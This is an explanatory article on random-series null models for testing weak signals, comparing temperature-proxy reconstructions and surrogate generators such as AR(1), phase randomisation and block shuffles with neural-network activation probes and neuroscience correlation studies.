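# Random-series null models for weak signals, from temperature proxies to neural-network probes

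## Temperature proxies, neural-network probes and the question they share

Reliable thermometer records with wide coverage go back only about 150 years, so paleoclimatologists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies, which are natural records that temperature helped to shape, such as tree-ring widths, coral chemistry and the isotopes in glacier ice. Researchers who study neural networks face a similar statistical problem. A network that processes a text computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers fit a small model, called a probe, to estimate some property of the text or of the network's behaviour from these activations. The target is the quantity being estimated, which is temperature for proxies and the chosen property for probes.

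Climate scientists test proxies by checking whether they predict measured temperature better than randomly generated series do. It is an open question whether the same comparison can judge a weak neural-network probe. No published work appears to have explicitly borrowed the climate test for this purpose, and each step in adapting it needs its own argument.

### How a temperature reconstruction works

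The U.S. National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first look for places where temperature plausibly governs the record. They often choose trees at high latitudes or altitudes, because growth near the edge of a species' range depends on climate. They then date each sample, so that the ring a tree grew in 1912 is matched with the thermometer readings from 1912. For years with both proxy and thermometer data, they can fit a model, typically a linear regression in which a year's temperature equals a constant, plus a weighted sum of that year's proxy values, plus an error.

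Researchers divide the years that have both proxy and thermometer records into a calibration period, which they use to fit the model's weights, and a validation period, on which they compare the model's predictions with the thermometer readings. If the predictions are good enough, they apply the same weights to earlier proxy values to estimate the temperature in each year before thermometer records began.

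The National Research Council illustrates the regression with an imaginary proxy whose correlation with temperature over 100 years is 0.88, so the fitted line accounts for 0.88², or 77 percent, of the temperature variation. Real proxies are much weaker. McShane and Wyner (2011), in *A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies*, noted that very few individual proxies, if any, explain an appreciable share of the yearly variation in local temperature. Tree growth, for example, also depends on rainfall, disease and much else. Researchers therefore combine many proxies, hoping that the temperature signal adds up while the other influences cancel.

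The procedure assumes that the relationship between proxy and temperature is linear and that it is stationary, meaning it was the same in 1400 as in 1950. Researchers can check both assumptions within the thermometer period, but for 1400 they have to rely on what they know about trees, corals and ice.

None of this undermines the field's main result. Anchukaitis and Smerdon (2022), in *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions*, concluded that the world was very likely warmer by the end of the 20th century than at any point in the previous thousand years or more. They also described how sparse the older evidence is. The reconstruction that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change featured in 2021 uses 210 proxies with yearly resolution, and fewer than 30 of them extend back before the year 800.

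### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind trains a probe on these activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team collects prompts labeled as attacks or harmless, runs each through the language model and records the activations at one layer near the middle. It then fits the probe to the labels without changing the language model. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products for each token and averages these sums over the tokens. The trained probe scores new, unlabeled prompts in the same way, and a score above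 a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard. The probe adds little computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

*Undercurrent* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that can run on a laptop. It sampled 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings, and recorded the activations of GPT-2, a small, old language model, at the last token of each comment. It then trained a probe for toxicity on 70 percent of the comments, used 15 percent to decide when to stop training, and tested the probe on the remaining 15 percent. The probe reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

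Probe targets can also be continuous, like temperature. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted probes that estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a historical figure died, from the activations at the end of the name.

| | Temperature reconstruction | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| One observation | A year | A text, or one token of it |
| Predictors | Proxies | Activations at one layer |
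| Target | Temperature | A property of the text or model |
| Source of known targets | Thermometer records | Labelled examples |
| Eventual use | Years before thermometers | Texts without labels |

Nobody can add years to the thermometer record, but a probe's developer can often write more examples or pay for more labels. In practice, though, Checkervarty (2026) observes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labels are scarce for exactly the properties people most want to monitor, and that developers usually have another language model write the examples.

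### More predictors than observations

McShane and Wyner worked with 1,138 proxies and 149 years of temperature. Setting 30 years aside for validation left 119 for the fit, which Kaplan points out in *Discussion of: A Statistical Analysis of Multiple Temperature Proxies* (2011) is about one year for every ten proxies. Probes can have even more inputs per example. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) had 8,192 activations and 100 examples for a probe that predicts whether a Llama model will answer a prompt or ask a clarifying question. The classifiers in *Beyond Language* (2026) had between 1,600 and 4,096 inputs and about 54 examples for each form of text.

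A regression of 119 years of temperatures on 1,138 proxies has one equation for each year and one unknown weight for each proxy. A system with so many more unknowns than equations ordinarily has infinitely many exact solutions, whatever the temperatures are. The regression would fit lottery numbers just as exactly, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the proxies track temperature. Statisticians call it overfitting when a model matches accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere.

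For yes-or-no labels there is an exact count. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) builds on a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Take N points described by n numbers each, with no accidental alignments among them. Of the 2^N ways to label the points, a linear classifier with an intercept can reproduce

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)]

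where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Whenever N is at most n + 1, the sum comes to 2^N, which is every labelling there is. A hundred prompts with 8,192 activations each are far inside that region. Even with 202 points and only 100 inputs, a linear classifier can reproduce half of all possible labellings without a single error. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked how often this matters in practice, using six datasets and the 28 layers of a language model. In 152 of the 168 combinations a linear classifier separated its training examples perfectly.

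Weak predictors make the problem worse. If all 1,138 proxies were noise and a researcher kept those whose correlation with temperature would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, about 57 would pass on average. A faintly informative proxy would be hard to distinguish from these, although one with a correlation of 0.88 would stand out.

The number of observations also tends to overstate how much independent information the data contain. One year's temperature resembles the last, and the National Research Council calculated that 45 years of validation data hold only about nine independent pieces of information on changes that take a decade or longer. Text examples can be similar to one another too. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe with 5,376 inputs on 2,625 examples, but the examples came from 226 families of related scenarios.

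### Held-out error and restrained fits

The first defence is to score a model only on data that played no part in the fit. For temperature the usual score is the root mean square error, or RMSE. If yₜ is the measured temperature in year t, ŷₜ the prediction and m the number of held-out years, then

RMSE = √[ Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / m ]

which is a typical size of error in degrees. R-squared puts the same errors on a scale without units:

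R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the held-out temperatures. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting ȳ gives 0. A model can do worse than that on held-out data, in which case the value is negative. Climate scientists call this quantity the coefficient of efficiency and distinguish it from the squared correlation. The National Research Council illustrated why with a hypothetical reconstruction that rises and falls exactly when temperature does but whose values are badly wrong. Its squared correlation with temperature is 1, and its coefficient of efficiency is −18.9.

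When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, holding out each part of the data in turn. Jalal-Kamali divided the 100 prompts into five groups and scored the probe on each group after fitting it on the other four. Random groups are unsuitable for temperature because the training data would include the years next to a held-out year, which are nearly identical to it. Climate scientists instead hold out runs of consecutive years, called holdout blocks.

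The second defence is to restrain the fit itself. Ordinary regression picks the weights β that make the sum of squared errors on the training data as small as possible. Ridge regression and the Lasso add a charge for large weights:

Ridge: sum of squared errors + λ Σ βⱼ²

Lasso: sum of squared errors + λ Σ |βⱼ|

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, there is no penalty; when it is very large, the weights shrink almost to zero and the model predicts the training average every time. The two penalties act differently on small weights. For a single predictor scaled so that its squared values sum to one, with λ at 0.4, ridge shrinks an ordinary regression weight of 0.5 to 0.36, and the Lasso shrinks it to 0.30. Ridge shrinks a weight of 0.1 to 0.07, but the Lasso sets it to exactly zero. The Lasso therefore drops most predictors, while ridge keeps them all with smaller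 weights. McShane and Wyner used the Lasso on their proxies, while Barenholtz and Jalal-Kamali each used ridge penalties on activations. In all three studies, λ was chosen by cross-validation on the training data alone, because tuning it on the held-out data would invalidate the test.

Limiting the fit and scoring it on held-out data give a trustworthy R², say 0.05, but judging whether 0.05 is impressive requires something to compare it with. Barenholtz notes that a probe's R² grows with the number of its inputs, and so reduced activation vectors of 2,048 to 4,096 numbers to 300 before comparing them with word vectors of that length.

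### Null models and the errors of a test

A *null hypothesis* is the claim that the relationship being tested does not exist, for example that a set of tree rings holds no information about temperature. A *null model* is a procedure that generates data for which this claim is true. One example is randomly shuffling the labels among a probe's training prompts, so that a prompt's label no longer depends on its content.

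The *p-value* is the probability that the null model produces a result at least as good as the real one. Jalal-Kamali shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the entire fitting procedure each time. From the sixteenth layer onward, no shuffled run matched the real accuracy. Counting the real run along with the 200 shuffled ones gives a p-value of 1 in 201, or about 0.005.

A test can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a signal declared where there is none, as when a standard analysis in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found traces of sentiment in an untrained network. A *false negative* is a real signal missed, as when a tree did record cold summers but the test classifies its record as noise. *Power* is the probability of detecting a signal that exists, and it depends heavily on sample size. In the part of the study that compares whole models, Jalal-Kamali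 calculated the power to detect a behaviour that one model shows on 30 percent of items and another never shows. At the strict significance threshold of 0.001, the difference has to appear on at least 11 items. The power is 1.7 percent with 20 items, where the expected number of differences is six, and 92 percent with 50 items.

Low power is a practical problem for probes because a small training set can make a readable property seem weakly represented. When Checkervarty cut the training data from 590 examples to 80, the AUROC of probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction fell by up to 0.21. Someone with only the 80 examples might have concluded that the activations contained little information about this property.

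A p-value always depends on the null model researchers choose. Jalal-Kamali's probe reached an accuracy of 0.87, compared with about 0.5 for shuffled labels. But a probe on a much smaller network, which had never produced the responses in question, reached 0.72 from the same prompts, because some prompts are more ambiguous than others. The margin over this second baseline is about 14 points instead of 37. McShane and Wyner had the same difficulty with temperature, where their proxies predicted better than some kinds of random series but worse than smoother kinds. A claim that a weak signal is better than chance is therefore incomplete unless it includes the null model used for the comparison.

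## How to generate random series that are as smooth as the data

Smooth, slowly changing series resemble one another by accident much more often than jagged ones do, so a random series is a fair comparison for a tree-ring record only if it is about as smooth. Researchers measure smoothness by autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and a copy of itself shifted later by a number of steps called the lag. At a lag of one year, McShane and Wyner found an autocorrelation of nearly 0.6 in Northern Hemisphere land temperature and of 0.5 or more in a third of the proxies. The climate accounts for only part of the smoothness in proxies. Ault (2017), in *Reconciling disparate views on decadal climate variability from proxies and models*, points out that most natural archives carry information over from one period to the next, which makes slow fluctuations larger in the record than they were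 in the climate.

### Accidental correlations

A slowly drifting series makes only a few large swings in 149 years, so two unrelated series that both happen to be low early on and high later will be highly correlated. The statistician Udny Yule named such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) recounts his example, a correlation between the death rate and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold took up the problem in 1974, and Peter Phillips did so in 1986. McShane and Wyner illustrated it with 1,000 pairs of independent random walks (running totals of random steps), each 149 values long. The correlations within pairs were often large, whether positive or negative.

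For stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, a formula gives the size of the problem. If two unrelated series have n values each, the variance of their measured correlation is approximately

(1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ ρₓ(k) ρᵧ(k)]

where the sum runs over the lags k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ρₓ(k) and ρᵧ(k) are the two autocorrelations at lag k. Independent observations have no autocorrelation, which leaves 1/n. In the simplest kind of smooth series, the autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor with each lag, so it runs a, a², a³ in one series and b, b², b³ in the other. The sum is then ab + (ab)² + … = ab/(1 − ab), and the variance becomes (1/n)(1 + ab)/(1 − ab). Independent data would have the same variance with a sample of only

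n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

observations, which statisticians call the effective sample size. For 149 years of data it works out as follows.

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | Effective sample size | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 | Unrelated pairs that pass the naive threshold of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 0.235 | about 18% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.50 | more than half |

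If all 1,138 proxies were noise as smooth as temperature, with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6, about 200 would pass a 5 percent screen by chance, instead of the 57 expected without autocorrelation.

The formula depends only on the product ab, so pairing a smooth series with a jagged one does not produce excess correlations. Jagged random series therefore make a poor null model. Their autocorrelation is near zero, so their chance correlations with temperature have the narrow spread expected from 149 independent years. An uninformative proxy as smooth as temperature has the wider spread expected from 70 independent years, and one with an autocorrelation of 0.9 has the spread expected from about 45. An uninformative but smooth proxy will therefore often look impressive compared with the jagged series.

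Researchers could insert the effective sample size into a standard significance test, and some software does so. The *corr_ttest* function in Pyleoclim, a Python package for paleoclimate data, calculates that size as n(1 − g)/(1 + g), where g is a lag-one autocorrelation. With g at 0.6, this leaves 37 of the 149 years, about half as many as the formula above gives. The documentation for Pyleoclim's *corr_sig* calls the adjustment "rather ad-hoc" and warns that the data may not meet its assumptions. The main reason to simulate instead is that no such formula is available for a Lasso fitted to 1,138 proxies at once.

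Holding out data does not solve the problem either. Harris simulated the firing rates of ten brain cells over 200 trials, giving each cell slow random drifts, and used regression to predict a behavioural variable he had generated independently. A standard significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations. He then used cross-validation to count how often the cells predicted held-out trials better than the training average did. With randomly chosen test trials, they did so in every simulation. When he held out runs of consecutive trials, as climate scientists do, they still did so in 54 percent of simulations for a variable that switched between two values and in 92 percent for one that drifted continuously. Predicting each run only from earlier trials reduced the rate to 1 percent for the switching variable, but only to 61 percent for the drifting one. An accidental match between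 two slow drifts can continue from the training data into the test data, so a good score on a holdout block still needs to be compared with scores from random series.

### Series generated from a formula

The time-series literature calls random series of this kind surrogates. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) describes the general procedure, which is to state a null hypothesis, generate many surrogates that satisfy it while keeping other features of the data, calculate the same statistic for the surrogates and the real series, and see whether the real value is unusual. If it is not, the null hypothesis may be true, or the statistic may be poor at detecting the difference. The generators below differ in which features of the data they keep.

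**White noise** is the simplest option. Each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution. Shuffling the years of a real proxy has nearly the same effect, except that the shuffled series keeps the original values. Both methods remove all autocorrelation, but shuffling is still used for smooth data. *Multidecadal Cycles of the Climatic Index* (2026) compares 801 monthly sunspot values with a climate series. It shuffles the sunspot series 10,000 times and uses the 500th and 9,500th of the ordered correlations as thresholds. With 801 shuffled values, those thresholds are about ±0.06. Sunspot numbers rise and fall over roughly eleven years, so consecutive months are far from independent, and their correlation with an unrelated series that also changes slowly could easily fall outside those thresholds.

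**AR(1) series with one fixed φ** have memory. Each value is a fixed fraction φ of the last value plus fresh noise:

Xₜ = φXₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If φ is 0.5, the last value was 2.0 and the new noise is −0.3, then the next value is 0.5 × 2.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The autocorrelation at lag k is φᵏ, so a series with φ at 0.4 has almost no autocorrelation after five years (0.4⁵ is 0.01), while one with φ at 0.9 still has an autocorrelation of 0.35 after ten. A series that starts at zero varies too little in its first few steps, so programmers usually generate extra values and throw the early ones away.

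Climate scientists have disagreed about φ. Hans von Storch and colleagues tested reconstruction methods on simulated temperatures with added AR(1) noise, setting φ at 0.7. Ritson (2006), in *How Red are my Proxies?*, objected that seventy sets of North American tree rings, covering 1400 to 1980, gave an average near 0.15. He compared the loss of independent data points using the factor (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is 1.4 for a φ of 0.15 and 5.7 for a φ of 0.7 (Ritson printed 6.3). The proxies that McShane and Wyner examined also included lake sediments and cave deposits, and many were much smoother than Ritson's trees. They tried φ at 0.25 and 0.4, the average proxy autocorrelations that Michael Mann and colleagues had reported in 1998 and 2008. Any single value makes the random series too jagged to stand in for the smoothest proxies, which are the most likely to match temperature by accident.

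**AR(1) series with φ fitted to each proxy** address this. The researcher estimates φ from the first proxy, generates a random series with that value, and repeats this for the other 1,137. The random set then has the same mixture of smooth and jagged series as the real one. However, estimates of φ from short records are too low, by about (1 + 3φ)/n on average, so a true φ of 0.9 comes out near 0.83 when there are only 50 values. A single φ also cannot describe longer memory. In the temperature series, McShane and Wyner found that values up to four years back still helped predict the current one even when the more recent values were known, which would not happen in an AR(1) series. Harris tried to remove the drifts from his simulated cells by fitting an AR(1) model to each and keeping the residuals, but slow trends remained and the standard test still produced too many false positives.

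**Brownian motion** is a running total of random steps, or an AR(1) series with φ = 1. It has no average level to return to, and its variance grows with every step. It is not fitted to the proxies. White noise and Brownian motion are the two extremes of the AR(1) family, as McShane and Wyner point out, so a proxy set that predicts better than both has passed a severe test. A result worse than Brownian motion is harder to interpret, because a fairly jagged proxy with a real but weak signal could also predict worse.

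**Series with the full autocorrelation function** use the autocorrelation at every lag, not just the first. McShane and Wyner credit Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick with using this approach in 2005. One way to generate such series is to estimate the autocorrelations r(1), r(2), r(3) and so on from a proxy and arrange them in a square table Σ, with one row and one column per year, in which the entry for years i and j is r(|i − j|). The researcher then finds a triangular table L for which LLᵀ = Σ and multiplies it by a column of white noise. The result has the desired autocorrelation at every lag, on average. The estimates are unreliable at long lags because they rely on few pairs of years. With 149 years of data, only nine pairs are 140 years apart, so r(140) is mostly due to chance. A trend in the proxy also raises the autocorrelation at many lags, which makes the random series wander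 slowly in arbitrary directions instead of following the trend.

### Series rearranged from the data

The remaining generators avoid choosing a formula for the memory and instead rearrange the real series.

**Fourier phase randomisation** starts from the fact that any series of 149 values is the sum of a constant and 74 waves, which complete 1, 2, 3 and up to 74 cycles over the record. Each wave has an amplitude, or height, and a phase, which fixes when its peaks occur. The procedure has three steps:

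1. Compute the amplitudes and phases with a Fourier transform.
2. Keep every amplitude and replace every phase with a random angle between 0 and 360 degrees.
3. Add the waves up again.

A smooth series has large slow waves and small fast ones, and so does its randomised version. James Theiler and colleagues introduced the method in 1992 to test for nonlinear behaviour. In 1997, Ebisuzaki proposed using it to judge correlations between autocorrelated series without assuming an AR(1) model. Pyleoclim's documentation lists only one requirement, that the series be weakly stationary, meaning that its average and autocorrelations do not change over time.

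The method works badly when a series ends far from where it began. A sum of such waves repeats after 149 years, so the transform represents the record as a loop in which 1998 leads back to 1850. If the record has risen steadily, the loop has a sudden drop where it closes, and representing that drop takes many fast waves. Randomising the phases spreads this fast variation over the whole series. It also removes the drop, so the new series ends near where it began. Harris found both effects in his simulations. The randomised series were more jagged than the originals and predicted the target worse, which made the originals look significant when they were not. Wavelet randomisation, which shuffles short waves within each timescale, did better but still gave too many false positives.

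Phase randomisation also makes the values nearly normally distributed, because each is now a sum of many waves with random timing. A record that is flat apart from a few sharp spikes loses its spikes. **Amplitude adjustment** restores the original values. In the iterative version, published by Thomas Schreiber and Andreas Schmitz in 1996, the researcher alternates between resetting the wave heights to those of the real series and replacing the largest value with the largest real value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Each correction slightly disturbs the other, so the researcher repeats them until further rounds make no difference. If the last step restores the values, they match the real ones exactly and the autocorrelation matches closely. Trends remain a problem, because the wave heights still come from a record that starts and ends at different values.

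**Circular shifts** move the whole series by some number of years and wrap the values that pass the end around to the start. This keeps every value and nearly all of their order, so the random series is as smooth as the original except at the join, where a trend again produces a sudden jump. A more serious limit is that few shifts are usable. If values ten years apart are roughly independent, shifts must differ by at least ten years from each other and from the original. A record of 149 years allows only 13 such shifts. Even if the real alignment gives a stronger result than all 13, the p-value is 1/14, or about 0.07.

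**Block shuffles** cut the series into runs of consecutive years and put the runs in random order. With ten-year blocks, nine of every ten neighbouring pairs of years stay together, so a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6 falls only to about 0.54. At a lag of five years, half the pairs stay together, and at ten years none do. Longer blocks preserve more of the autocorrelation but allow fewer arrangements. A 150-year series cut into 30-year blocks has only 120 possible orders, and nearly all of them break up a long trend.

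| Generator | What it keeps | What it destroys | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise or full shuffle | Length; a shuffle also keeps the values | All autocorrelation | Proxy and target are both smooth |
| AR(1), one φ | An average lag-one autocorrelation | Differences in smoothness between proxies | Some proxies are much smoother than average |
| AR(1), fitted φ | Each proxy's lag-one autocorrelation | Longer memory, cycles, trends | Short records, slow cycles |
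| Brownian motion | Nothing specific to the data | Any tendency to return to an average | Data are less smooth, so weak signals lose |
| Full autocorrelation function | Estimated autocorrelation at every lag | Timing, distribution of values | Short records, trends |
| Phase randomisation | Height of every wave | Timing, spikes, skewed values | Record ends far from where it began |
| Amplitude adjustment | All values; wave heights closely | Timing, abrupt events | Record ends far from where it began |
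| Circular shift | Values and order, except at the join | Alignment with the target | Trends; too few independent shifts |
| Block shuffle | Values, and order within blocks | Patterns longer than a block | Memory outlasts the blocks; too few blocks |

A trend causes problems throughout the table, and temperature since 1850 has a strong one. Subtracting the trend before the test, as is often suggested, discards the warming, which is the largest change the proxies could have recorded. Harris also warns that detrending is safe only if it removes the autocorrelation very accurately.

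These methods also lose the resemblance between proxies when they are applied to one proxy at a time. Trees on neighbouring mountains share good and bad years, but 1,138 separately generated series are independent of each other. This is easy to fix for two of the methods. Adding the same random angles to the phases of every proxy, or shifting every proxy by the same number of years, keeps the relationships among proxies while breaking their link with temperature.

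### How climate scientists screen proxies now

Researchers can include a proxy in a temperature reconstruction on physical grounds, because they understand how the organism or deposit responds to warmth, or on statistical grounds, because it correlates with nearby thermometers. Mann and colleagues' 2008 study screened proxies statistically, keeping those whose correlation with the closest local temperature series exceeded a threshold. McShane and Wyner objected that autocorrelation makes the usual thresholds unreliable, and that a screen using the entire thermometer record leaves no years truly held out. Because of this second problem, if the real proxies have been screened, the random series must go through the same screen, or the comparison favours the proxies.

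The standard warning comes from a study of a stalagmite in Crystal Cave, California. Staryl McCabe-Glynn and colleagues interpreted its oxygen isotopes as a record of sea surface temperature in part of the western Pacific because the two were correlated. In 2016, Jun Hu and Julien Emile-Geay argued that the correlation was an artefact, because the original analysis had ignored both the uncertainty in the stalagmite's dates and the reduction in independent observations caused by smoothing the data. Their fuller 2017 paper with Judson Partin added the problem of multiple tests. When researchers compare one stalagmite with hundreds of patches of ocean, some patches will match by chance.

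Khider (2022) repeated the analysis with newer ocean data to demonstrate Pyleoclim. Only one of 327 patches of ocean had a significant correlation with the published record, although 327 independent tests at the 5 percent level should produce about 16 false positives. For one patch in the region of the original claim, the correlation with the published record was above 0.32. When the analysis replaced the published dates with 1,000 other plausible sets of dates, most of the correlations were far lower, and a substantial fraction were negative. No significant correlation remained after allowing for autocorrelation, multiple tests and dating errors. Random series of the right smoothness account only for autocorrelation, so they would not have been enough here.

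Phase randomisation is now the default in the field's software. Pyleoclim uses it unless the user selects AR(1) series or the adjusted formula. Emile-Geay and McKay made it the default in *pvalMonteCarlo*, a function in the R package GeoChronR, and *surrogateCor*, in the R package astrochron, uses Ebisuzaki's method. By default, GeoChronR's function generates 100 random series and Pyleoclim's generates 1,000. When the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.022 with 100 series and 0.007 with 1,000, so borderline results from 100 series are unreliable.

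Recent climate papers mostly follow this pattern. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) uses Ebisuzaki's method to judge the skill of its reconstruction and the correlations between physical variables. Amplitude-adjusted series are common in related work on modern climate. *A Revisit of Large-Scale Patterns in Middle Stratospheric Circulation Variations* (2025) generates 1,000 of them to test a link between the stratosphere and sea surface temperature. *Wintertime Cross-correlational Structures between Sea Surface Temperature Anomaly and Atmospheric-and-Oceanic Fields* (2025) generates 1,000 pairs for each patch of the sea between Korea and Japan.

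No choice of generator helps much when the proxies are very smooth. Esper (2025) selected 35 of 126 long proxy records because they agreed with a 2,000-year temperature reconstruction, but acknowledged that the smoothed records had autocorrelations above 0.99, which left the selection with limited statistical support. If two series of 2,000 values each have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99, they contain about 20 independent observations, and their correlation has to reach 0.44 to be significant. Esper also examined the millennia before those 2,000 years, which played no part in the selection. In that earlier period, the average correlation between pairs of selected records was 0.30, against 0.04 for the rejected records. A shared climate signal would produce this increase, although it was not statistically significant. The selected records' average correlation of 0.33 over the 2,000 years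 used for selection means little, because records chosen for resembling the same target will resemble each other.

### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists routinely record thousands of cells and look for those whose activity follows some variable, so accidental correlations are a constant risk. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a typical case, in which a mouse sees images mostly on the left for the first 100 trials and mostly on the right afterwards. If the electrode slips away from a cell after trial 100, the cell seems to respond to left-hand images.

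Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, compared the firing rates of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5 percent of neurons, and for 34.7 percent after a strict correction for the number of tests. A list of random numbers, which has no autocorrelation, correlated significantly with only 4.9 percent of neurons, as the formula with the product ab predicts. When Meijer filtered out the slow trends in the price, the share of significant neurons dropped sharply.

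He then tried three null models. When he shuffled the prices, 41.5 percent of neurons were still significant. Comparing each neuron with 1,000 stretches of real Bitcoin prices from other dates left 5.6 percent significant, close to the 5 percent that a correct test should give. The third method, which Harris calls the linear shift, gave 4.2 percent. It compares the middle part of one series with the matching part of the other, and then with parts that start earlier or later. It never joins the end of a series to its beginning, as a circular shift does, but it leaves some data unused. In Harris's simulations it produced false positives in fewer than 3 percent of cases and detected a real relationship in 89 to 100 percent. Its guarantee holds only if one of the two series is stationary.

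Using stretches of Bitcoin prices from other dates is a version of what Harris calls session permutation, in which researchers pair the brain activity from one session with the behaviour from another. Every series in the comparison is real, so researchers don't have to model its trends, jumps or odd distributions. The method requires at least five sessions, since five can be paired in 120 ways and four in only 24. Harris had even better results when the experimenter had generated the target by a known random rule. The researcher can then use the rule to generate as many alternative targets as needed, refit the prediction model to each, and check whether the real target was easier to predict. Climate scientists can use neither method with thermometer records, because there is only one history of temperature since 1850 and it wasn't generated by a known random rule.

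*Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) compared generators of random series on real recordings. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain activity of 121 people while they listened to a story of nearly 15 minutes. A linear model used the recordings to reconstruct features of the speech, such as its changing loudness, and the researchers correlated each reconstruction with the real feature. One of the highest correlations came from loudness filtered down to a nearly pure, slow wave, which contains almost no information about the speech. Such a wave is easy to match, so its correlation is high even without a real relationship.

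The four null models the researchers tried gave clearly different results for loudness in five-second windows. Shuffling produced correlations packed tightly around zero, which would have made almost anything look significant. Circular shifts gave an average above zero, because small shifts left the series nearly aligned with the original. Phase randomisation produced a broad, smooth distribution, but removed the sudden onsets characteristic of speech. The researchers preferred to compare each reconstruction with a real excerpt from another part of the story. They argue that no generator is best for every purpose, because each represents a different null hypothesis. A shuffle tests whether the brain follows this speech better than structureless noise, whereas a real excerpt tests whether it follows this speech better than other speech. They also suggest checking that the null correlations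 from any generator of this kind average zero.

Geirnaert and colleagues also use the spread of those correlations. They transform each one to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a variance of 1/(N − 3) for N independent observations. Since their observations are not independent, they estimate the variance from the null correlations instead. Their significance thresholds differed by only 0.5 percent on average from those obtained with up to 100,000 random pairings per participant. The variance formula can also be solved for N to find the effective sample size that a generator implies. If the generated series' correlations with temperature have a standard deviation of 0.12, the 149 years are worth about 72 independent ones. A standard deviation of 0.08 would mean that nearly every year in the generated series is independent, so the series are too jagged for the data.

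Geirnaert and colleagues fit their model once and change only the feature it has to match. This suits their question of whether a finished reconstruction is related to the speech. McShane and Wyner refit the Lasso, and choose its penalty again, for every new set of random series. They have 1,138 predictors and 119 training years, so much of the apparent skill could come from the fitting itself. Measuring how much requires a null model that repeats the fitting.

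## The 2011 test of 1,138 temperature proxies against random series

By 2011, climate scientists had been testing reconstructions against simulated noise for more than a decade, but they disagreed about how smooth the noise should be and how much of the reconstruction procedure to repeat on it. McShane and Wyner tried five kinds of random series, from white noise to Brownian motion, and repeated the entire fitting procedure on each.

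### The RE statistic and its thresholds

Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1998), in *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries*, estimated Northern Hemisphere temperature back to 1400. A later extension of their curve became known as the "hockey stick", because it is fairly flat for centuries and then rises steeply. They calibrated their model on the years 1902 to 1980 and validated it on 1854 to 1901. Their main score was the one most climate scientists call reduction of error, or RE:

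RE = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ_c)²

The sums run over the validation years, and ȳ_c is the average temperature of the calibration period. A model that always predicts this average has an RE of 0. The coefficient of efficiency, or CE, uses the average of the validation period instead.

No formula gives the RE to expect by chance, so researchers estimate it by simulation. Mann and colleagues assumed AR(1) noise with φ near 0.2 and concluded that any positive RE in the validation period was significant at the 99 percent level. This is plausible for jagged noise, because a random series with the same average and variance as temperature but no relation to it has about twice the squared error of a constant prediction, which makes RE about −1.

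*Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2005) argued that this noise was too jagged and that the simulation had left out an important step, in which the 1998 study condensed groups of tree-ring records into principal components. These are weighted sums that capture as much of the records' variation as possible. The usual calculation first subtracts each record's average over its full length, but the 1998 program subtracted the average for 1902 to 1980. This gives extra weight to any record whose 20th-century values differ from its earlier ones.

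To see how this affected noise, McIntyre and McKitrick generated 10,000 sets of 70 random series with the full autocorrelation functions of 70 North American tree-ring records, but no trend. They calculated the first principal component of each set and checked whether its average for 1902 to 1980 was at least one standard deviation away from its average since 1400. It was in 15 percent of the sets with the usual calculation, and in more than 99 percent with the 1998 calculation. The National Research Council agreed that the 1998 method can create false trends, although it considered reconstructions by linear regression generally reasonable.

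Finally, they used each random component to predict temperature, fitting on 1901 to 1980 and scoring on 1854 to 1901. One percent of the components had an RE above 0.59. The 1998 study had reported 0.51 for the part of its reconstruction that begins in 1400, which is well above a threshold of 0 but only at the 90th percentile of the random components. The 0.59 threshold reflects both smoother noise and the extra processing step, so the gap between 0 and 0.59 does not measure the effect of smoothness alone. McIntyre and McKitrick concluded more generally that a threshold simulated for one procedure may be wrong for another, even when the procedures look nearly the same.

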